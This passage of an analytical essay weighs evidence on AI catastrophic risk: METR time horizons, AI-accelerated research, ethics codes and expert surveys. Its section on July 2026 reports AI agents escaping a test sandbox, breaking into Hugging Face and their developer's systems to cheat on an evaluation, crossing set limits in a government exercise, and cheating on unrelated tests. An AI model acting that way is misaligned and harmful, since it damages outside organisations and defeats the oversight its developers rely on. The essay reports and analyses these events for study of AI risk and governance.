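The two groups also work in different cultures. Company researchers said they discussed recursive self-improvement regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. A doctoral student said academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture.

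Company researchers see the newest systems before anyone else, which could be a good reason to trust their judgement. One recalled hearing a series of arguments about what AI could not do, all of which turned out to be false. But several interviewees pointed out that true believers leave universities to join the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. As in Field's survey, the people closest to the subject are more convinced, but this alone does not show how much of the difference comes from what they have learned.

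### Four disputed points

Together, the studies suggest that much of the disagreement depends on four questions.

*How far and how fast will AI's capabilities grow?* In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups differed much more on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. Some sceptics thought that a few tasks would still need people for a long time, and that AI would have to become physically capable before it could do great damage.

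Much of the disagreement is about timing. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the concerned group gave 40%. Someone who expects the danger to come in several centuries can reasonably give it a tiny probability this century.

*Can AI research speed itself up?* Almost all the interviewees thought AI could in principle improve itself, but they disagreed about what would hold it back. Eleven mentioned a shortage of computing power and five a shortage of data. Many also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments before it learns to choose which ones are worth doing.

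That distinction greatly affects the speed of progress. Suppose carrying out experiments takes 80% of a project's time and choosing them takes 20%. If AI carries out experiments ten times faster, the project takes 28% as long, so research goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI carried them out instantly, research could go only five times faster while people still chose the experiments. If AI can also choose well, that limit disappears, and computing power and data become the main constraints. One company researcher thought the threshold was whether a model can judge its own answers.

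Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI would develop dangerous goals and whether anyone would notice. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control on its own. Sceptics in the institute's study said that an AI could just as easily turn out benevolent, and that testing and better alignment methods would probably deal with the problem. Concerned participants thought that very few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so developers would have to aim a system at them precisely.

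Whether people would notice the goals matters as much as whether they arise, since developers can retrain or withdraw a system they know is dangerous. The institute asked whether, by 2030, researchers would be able to show by robust theoretical reasoning that a language model cannot describe violence. If they could, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 8%. Several explained that such a proof would require a much deeper understanding of what goes on inside a model. These participants were not worried about violent text itself.

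*Would warnings come in time, and would people heed them?* Sceptics expected dangers to become visible while AI was still weak enough to control, giving people time to learn by trial and error. Concerned participants replied that companies and governments have strong incentives to keep developing AI despite warnings, though some of these participants had become more optimistic when politicians responded to GPT-4.

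Outsiders may also not see the warnings. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected them to release it to the public. People also disagree about what a warning means. If METR found that an AI system could copy itself and evade shutdown, some concerned participants would worry more because the danger was closer, while others would worry less because the tests had worked.

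Interviewees were split on whether to decide in advance on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. A precise limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the real danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Most interviewees preferred rules that make companies disclose what their systems can do.

Rosenberg and colleagues also list the difficulty of killing everyone, which Gary Marcus stresses too, but it explains only part of the gap. When the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' median estimates were still 1% and 32%.

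The four questions affect one another. If AI speeds up AI research, people will have less time to act after the first warning. If developers could read a system's goals reliably, fast progress would be less dangerous.

### Theory against experience

Participants in the institute's study also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and no real examples. Their starting point was that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of doom have a poor record. One mentioned the Y2K scare, when people feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

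The concerned participants gave more weight to theory, but they also appealed to experience. When humans spread across the world, they drove many of the large mammals on most continents to extinction, and this is the relevant precedent if AI is more like a new species than a new machine. Experience alone cannot settle the disagreement, because people first have to decide which part of the past resembles AI.

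Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while people worried about the risk said that survival would require many things to go right. Both descriptions can be accurate, so counting the steps in an argument does not settle the disagreement either. People find one or the other more natural depending on what they expect to happen if nobody does anything unusual.

Distrust of theory would have to be very strong to explain the sceptics' estimates on its own. Suppose that the argument for extinction, if sound, implies a 50% risk by 2100, and that the risk is otherwise 0.1%. Someone who gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound should put the risk at about 25%, and someone who gives it a 1% chance should put the risk at about 0.6%. Reaching the sceptics' 0.12% would require giving it about one chance in 2,500. Few people could justify odds that low merely by pointing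 out that long arguments are often wrong. The sceptics' figure makes more sense if it also reflects their views on timing, since a sound argument about the year 2450 would add almost nothing to the risk before 2100.

Sceptics are right that an argument nobody can test deserves less trust. But waiting for a demonstration of the danger before acting is safe only if the demonstration comes well before any catastrophe, and researchers disagree about whether it would.

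## What AI systems have shown on the disputed points

Events in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on all four disputed questions, which concern AI's capabilities, its effect on AI research, its goals, and people's response to warnings. The 22 forecasters who debated the risk in 2023 had almost none of this evidence.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures capability by *time horizon*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a task, records how long they take, and has an AI agent try the same task, usually six times. The agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks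 that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The best public models have since reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. If the faster rate held, models would be completing tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

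METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check most of the answers. The professionals had never seen the projects before, so their times resemble those of a new hire. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not show that an agent can replace an employee for three days.

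The time horizon figures are also rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's working speeds would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a doubling is not always the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems got from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both steps are tenfold.

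Records from inside the companies show lower success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

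Agents' success seems to depend more on the kind of task than on its length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model.

The writer Ramez Naam uses records such as OpenAI's to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolations of METR's trend implied that the best models in September would complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes that OpenAI's records support.

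The gap is real, but smaller than this comparison suggests. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratio fell to 33. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation by others. METR itself found up to 27 hours at 50% reliability, and its figure at 80% would be shorter. The success rate in OpenAI's records falls so slowly as tasks get longer that the task length at which it reaches 80% is bound to be very short, even for agents that finish a third of the tasks that would take a person most of a day.

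In the same records, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But the two months are hard to compare, because employees may have given agents different work as they learned what the agents could do.

Sceptics can also point out that the measured speed-up may be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. A company could resolve much of this dispute by testing every new model on the same set of ordinary, messy tasks from its own work. If success on those tasks stalled while METR's horizon kept doubling, Naam would be largely right.

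### Whether AI speeds up AI research

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

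The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

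Progress at twice the speed is not yet an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI would contribute enough to produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps accelerating even if a company never adds another researcher or chip.

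Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- *The return to research.* Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort goes with about a 1% gain in efficiency. This number is 1.
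- *The effect of algorithms on capability.* On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic's own index adapts, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. In the units of the model this number is 6.5.
- *The effect of capability on research.* This is the extra research effort that comes from one more index point, and nobody has measured it directly. Call it *g*.

Acceleration sustains itself if 1 × 6.5 × *g* is greater than 1, so *g* must be above about 0.15. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

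Cunningham and colleagues estimated the real value from two Claude models 16 points apart, one released in February 2025 and the other in 2026. In a survey, Anthropic engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive by the end of that period. That is a gain of about 9% per point, because sixteen successive increases of 9% multiply to about four. Increases of 15% would have made the engineers roughly ten times as productive.

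At 9%, the loop has about 60% of the strength required for a runaway process. An initial 10% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, totaling about 25%. AI can therefore speed up research considerably without starting a runaway process, and METR's finding is compatible with this estimate.

The 9% estimate is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers exaggerated, which would make the true figure lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and most of the gain probably came near the end. If productivity rose from twice to four times the original level over the last four points, the gain would have been 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the return has been rising and that they cannot rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

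METR's report alarmed people who were already worried. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert its estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will reach the point in 2027 where it would rather do research with AI systems alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

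A sceptic can read the same numbers as a single jump, in which one unusually good model appeared and progress then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone fit this reading but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models do not. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for a speed-up to end. AI may help with only some parts of the work, and some of those parts can improve only so far. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency, however good the agent that rewrites it. Progress would then come in spurts, each ending when the parts AI cannot improve begin to limit the rest.

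People expected that choosing which experiments to run would remain one of the slow parts of AI research, and recent evidence on this is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that compared how well Claude and human researchers make decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026.

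METR gave models a more open-ended task, designing new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, though they had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Opus 5.5. Models are probably weaker at such tasks partly because companies train them best on tasks with checkable answers, and a computer can't check whether a question was worth asking.

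The decisive evidence would be a company whose progress kept accelerating while its staff and computing power stayed the same, but no company is likely to hold these fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead a randomised trial of how much more work researchers get done with a more capable model. If the gain rose above 15% per index point and stayed there, the case for a coming explosion would be much stronger.

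### Whether AI can do alignment research

Faster research is less dangerous if it also makes AI safer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. The company says it already has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and that people still decide which ideas to pursue.

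METR's result is a reason for caution, because designing tests of AI systems is also part of safety work. An agent that can only carry out well-defined tasks will speed up alignment research where people have already defined the problem, and much of the difficulty is in defining it.

People worried about AGI can see a dangerous imbalance here, because work on making a model more capable usually produces a score that agents can improve, while nobody has a score for whether a superintelligence would be safe. A sceptic can answer that people still set the priorities, at least at OpenAI, but that depends on people keeping up with what the agents produce. A good test would be to have agents and experts propose safety methods for a new problem, then have researchers try all of them and see whose work better.

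### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July and could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose it was, according to HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

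According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), OpenAI had found by the end of July that the agents had reached more outside organisations than it first reported. In late August, OpenAI and two outside research firms published technical reports showing that agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems in two incidents on 19 July. Anthropic and Meta had by then disclosed similar incidents, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI shocked the world when its AI agents hacked another company*.

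The UK government's AI Security Institute saw milder behaviour of the same kind in a hacking exercise on simulated networks. It told the agents which systems they could attack and which they had to leave alone. OpenAI says the institute found 19 cases in which agents went beyond those limits. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another laboratory's models.

### Dangerous goals or too much zeal

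OpenAI explains the July incident as an extreme effort to do an assigned task. In a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, the company said its models spent a great deal of computing power on reaching the internet "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". This account fits Yann LeCun's view that the agents did what their makers asked. Nothing in the public reports suggests that the models sought freedom or power for its own sake, or had any use for Hugging Face beyond the test.

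OpenAI's models had also cheated on tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the motives and abilities of AI agents, finds this harder to explain away. A model in a hacking test might reasonably treat every computer as a target, but that does not excuse cheating on other tests. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), Ladish compares the models to a pupil who cheats in every class, not just computer class. The British exercise also counts against a simple misunderstanding, since the instructions named systems that were off limits.

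An overzealous agent can still be dangerous. An agent that breaks into another company to get a better test score seeks access because it helps with a goal, and it needs no malice or wish to survive to do so. To that extent, the incidents support the central step of the argument from instrumental convergence. They also fit Paul Christiano's worry about agents trained to maximize reward.

MIRI's prediction of a takeover depends on a system having a goal that outlasts its task, and the incidents don't show one. An overzealous agent stops when it has its answer. Better-sealed test environments and training that penalises agents for crossing limits might be enough to deal with this behaviour. But if a system had lasting goals of its own, the same penalties could teach it to avoid detection.

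Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by watching what agents do when breaking a rule no longer helps with the task. If agents gave up their access as soon as a test ended, and stopped cheating when they had an honest way to succeed, zeal for the task would explain most of what has happened. If they kept the access or hid it, that explanation would fail. The 2023 forecasters had used a stricter standard, which included self-copying and evading shutdown. The July agents acquired resources, but the public accounts do not describe them resisting shutdown.

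It would also help to know how often this happens, because nineteen violations in a hundred runs would suggest routine behavior, while nineteen in a million would suggest a rare accident.

### Whether warnings lead to protection

Sceptics expected that dangers would become visible early and that people would respond. The first part came true in July, when AI agents did something alarming that caused limited damage and became public within days.

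After the break-in, OpenAI published an investigation and let outsiders publish theirs, and two competitors disclosed incidents that they might have kept quiet. Dario Amodei gave the break-in as one of two reasons for wanting slower development. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a model in September after it did badly in alignment tests. Anthropic delayed training its next model. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models.

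Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier, smaller signs of trouble that did not prevent the break-in. A kill switch can fail in the same way, because it helps only once somebody notices a problem and knows which model to stop. When agents entered OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, Hugging Face had detected its intruder three days earlier but still did not know where the intruder came from.

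A little over four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's announcement of its delay. At the rate METR measured, the time horizon of the best models more than doubles over that period. Most of the protective steps were also voluntary, and a company under more commercial pressure could reverse them. The events therefore support the expectation that people react to incidents, but they don't yet show that people react fast enough to prevent the next one.

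Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said publishing that evidence could help other developers go faster, which is a fair concern for anyone who fears a race. But the redactions also leave outsiders unable to judge one of the most important claims in the debate. Naam, who thinks forecasters exaggerate, calls the redactions irresponsible, and Mowshowitz, who fears that AI may kill everyone, wants Congress to obtain the full report.

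Regularly published figures would test the sceptics' expectation better than any single incident. For each new model, companies could report how often its agents cross set limits under the same conditions, how serious the worst cases are, and how long people take to notice. If all three fell as models became more capable, that would show that learning from small failures was working. If agents crossed limits less often but people took longer to notice, the agents might only have become better at hiding what they did.

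## Ethical guidelines and professional rules

Most steps AI companies took after the break-ins of July 2026 were voluntary. By then, researchers, governments and professional societies had spent almost ten years writing down how developers should behave. Little of what they wrote covers losing control of an advanced system, and the parts that do are hard to enforce.

### Principles

The best-known early list, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), came out of a conference of academics and company researchers. The organisers surveyed participants before and during the meeting, and each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of them, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

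Five of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles appear under "Longer-term issues". Under these five, catastrophic and existential risks need planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", and systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly need "strict safety and control measures". Superintelligence should benefit all of humanity, not one state or organisation. Other principles in the list say that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI.

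The wording of the principles leaves the hard questions open, which made it easier to reach 90% agreement. One principle warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, signed and took this as a reason to prepare for AI that is as capable as possible. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also signed. He agreed with the sentence but disliked the hint that superhuman AI might be close, which he thought distracted from job losses and terrorism. The phrase "expected impact" is similarly flexible, since someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero can sign and conclude that almost no effort is needed.

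Governments followed with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that its principles had 47 adherents, including the European Union, when it last revised them (OECD, 2024). That revision added the clause closest to loss of control, which calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The text doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction. The risks it lists concern harmful bias, human rights (including safety, security and privacy), labour rights and intellectual property.

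UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. It states that "final human determination should apply" when a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. It also accepts that people may cede control to AI in limited contexts, but states that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". This second passage concerns who is accountable for what a system does, and a company can be fully accountable for a system that nobody can stop.

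Most of UNESCO's text concerns subjects other than safety. The chapter on principles has five paragraphs on transparency, three each on fairness and privacy, and one on safety and security. The eleven policy areas that follow include data, gender, culture and health, but none is devoted to safety. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2026), a catalogue of AI policies, still lists the 2021 text and describes its implementation as voluntary. OECD recommendations are not legally binding either, though governments that adhere to them make a political commitment.

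This emphasis was close to what researchers wanted at the time. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked 524 published machine-learning researchers which issues companies and governments most needed to manage over the next ten years (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. The principles therefore fit the harms that Timnit Gebru and her colleagues stress much better than the ones MIRI fears.

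### Professional codes and conference rules

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, wrote its 2018 code of ethics for individuals. The code calls on them to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine-learning systems, according to *ACM’s Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals*. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the same clause requires its makers to reassess them frequently or not deploy it. Taken literally, this requirement would apply to every frontier model.

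Members must also report signs of danger. If their leaders do nothing, the ACM code says that it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", after careful thought, because a mistaken report can do harm too. Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic fits that description fairly well. But the code can't protect an employee who speaks out. An ACM committee rules on complaints, and the society can expel a member, but a researcher needs neither membership nor a licence to train a frontier model, whereas a doctor who loses a medical licence has to stop practising. The AAAI's adaptation of the code for AI professionals has the same weakness.

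Conferences have a stronger sanction because they can reject papers, and researchers' careers depend on publishing. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. Ethics advisers also reviewed some submissions, and Zhang and colleagues report that the conference rejected, on ethical grounds, four of the more than 9,000 papers submitted.

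NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year and replaced it with a checklist. Authors must state, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society, and may answer no if they give a reason. The conference has since added a code of ethics, and reviewers can refer a worrying paper to specialists. ICML, another leading conference, introduced its own impact statement in 2024, but offered authors a stock sentence saying that their work has many possible consequences and none needs highlighting. Organisers can check that a paper includes such a statement, but they cannot check whether anyone thought about it.

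These rules also cover only work that researchers submit for review, so they don't apply when a company trains a model and keeps the methods secret.

### Whether guidelines change what people do

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI guidelines in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Five principles appeared in more than half of them:

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 |
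|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and documents that used the same word often differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who should act on it. A 2023 review of 200 guidelines by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues found much the same leading themes. Organisations have clearly borrowed vocabulary from one another, but the shared wording does not show whether anyone builds AI differently as a result.

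In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical choice. They told only some participants to consider the ACM code. These participants' choices did not detectably differ from the others'.

This result suggests that publishing a code may not be enough, but the test was mild. Participants saw the code once, in a questionnaire, and faced no consequences for ignoring it. With 168 people, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. It did not test what effect a code would have if an employer trained people in it and dismissed those who broke it.

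Studies of the NeurIPS statements examined what authors wrote, so they can't show whether writing the statements changed the research. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all the 2020 statements and looked at, among other things, how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded that a future requirement would need better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Researchers do not seem to object to such scrutiny in principle, since 59% of respondents to a survey by Zhang and colleagues agreed that institutions should review the ethics of work before publishing it.

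The clearest change in a company's behaviour came from employees acting together. In 2018 more than 3,000 people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer-vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Zhang and colleagues found that 31% of all their respondents would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but the Google case shows that a company may give way to staff it can't easily replace. It helped that the employees had a particular contract to object to. Someone worried about loss of control has nothing that specific to oppose until a company says in advance what would count as going too far.

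### Fifty practices for AGI companies

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) measured support for more specific proposals in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. In April and May 2023 they asked 92 specialists how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 of the specialists replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and fewer than 5% disagreed.

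Seven practices for companies had 98% support: assessing a model's risks before deploying it, testing it for dangerous capabilities, hiring outside auditors, having outsiders attack it to find its faults (red teaming), restricting how customers can use it, monitoring what they do with it, and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it. The table gives average scores for some of the 50 practices, from 2 if everyone strongly agreed to −2 if everyone strongly disagreed.

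| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Pause development if "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" appear | 1.6 |
| Have and practise an emergency plan | 1.6 |
| Contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.3 |
| Treat use inside the company like release outside it | 1.0 |
| Tell the government before deploying a powerful model | 0.9 |
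| Let researchers from rival companies examine a model first | 0.7 |
| Don't deploy a model far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Tell rival companies before deploying a powerful model | 0.4 |

Only the last of these failed to get a majority. About 42% agreed with it, and most of the rest were neutral or didn't know.

The low score for internal use looks like a mistake after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A company that followed every deployment rule but treated its own laboratory as safe could have had the same accident.

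People from the companies agreed with the list most, averaging 1.54 across all 50 statements, compared with 1.36 in nonprofits and think tanks and 1.16 in universities. But they were less keen on telling the government about a coming model (0.5, against 1.5 among academics) and on pausing when a model proves dangerous (1.4, against 1.9 among everyone else), both of which would limit a company's freedom of action. The groups were too small for the differences on single statements to be statistically significant, so these differences are at most suggestive.

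Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge a bias towards experts they knew. About half the respondents worked at AI companies. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, and others, such as Stuart Russell and Toby Ord, are known for warning about existential risk. Prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus aren't among those named, though another 18 respondents stayed anonymous. The result is therefore a consensus among people who already took AGI seriously.

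The statements were also abstract, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that this raised agreement. None of the statements sets a date, so two people can both want a company to pause at "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" even if one thinks today's models have reached that point and the other expects no model ever will.

### From human control to a duty someone can check

Comparing these documents can show whether and how a concern about losing control of AI becomes something an inspector could verify.

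| Source | What developers should do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles | Leave it to people whether to delegate decisions to AI | Almost nothing |
| OECD principles | Have a way to override, repair or decommission a harmful system | Whether a way exists |
| Schuett and colleagues' list | Have and practise an emergency plan, which might include switching systems off | Whether there is a plan, and when staff last practised it |
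| An invented rule | Stop every running copy of a model within an hour, in a surprise drill twice a year | Whether staff managed it |

Each row is easier to check than the one above it. A fire drill is a fair comparison, because an inspector doesn't need a theory of fire to check whether people can leave a building in three minutes.

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues could find no public information on whether any of the companies had an emergency plan. None of the documents sets a time limit, names the person who may order a shutdown, gives outsiders the right to watch, or attaches a penalty. Companies' own safety frameworks and binding law are meant to supply those details.

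Even the hypothetical rule, like a kill switch, would help only once somebody had noticed the problem. The drill also assumes that every copy of the model is on computers the company controls, so it would not affect any copy the model had made of itself on other computers.

### Which research experts would pay for

Closing that gap takes research as well as rules. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 specialists, about a tenth of those invited, rated areas of technical work between December 2024 and March 2025. Each person rated only a few areas they knew well, from a list of 105.

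They scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores. The table shows the top four and three others, with the number of ratings in brackets.

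| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
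| Finding abilities that a model hides or nobody has measured | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.0 |

Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and it would have come sixth if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5. The results for monitoring agents and for finding hidden abilities deserve more trust because more people rated those areas. Specialists may also have favoured their own subjects, which nobody can check because the survey was anonymous.

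The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order. The specialists gave high ratings to methods for measuring and monitoring AI, and low ratings to theoretical work on why neural networks learn. They considered several security problems, including a model copying itself to outside computers, important but too hard for a two-year, $10 million project. They therefore expected faster progress in detecting a dangerous system than in confining one, which is worrying for anyone who expects to need both soon. A project with more money and time might score differently.

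### Agreeing on practices while disagreeing about risk

Neither survey collected respondents' p(doom), so neither directly shows that people with very different estimates want the same practices. Still, a broader group also supports more safety work. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of machine-learning authors wanted AI safety to have higher priority, up from 47% in 2016, although the 2016 survey used a different definition of safety. Respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey, whose estimates of extinction risk ranged from zero to very high, also tended to want safety to have higher priority.

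The same work can address several concerns. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths, so a specialist who thinks extinction is impossible could still give a research area the highest rating.

The other reason is that both low and high estimates of the risk justify the cost of a great deal of testing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the median sceptic's final estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's was 20%. If such a catastrophe would kill about eight billion people, and careful testing removed one hundredth of the risk, testing would save about 96,000 lives in expectation by the sceptic's estimate and 16 million by the concerned participant's.

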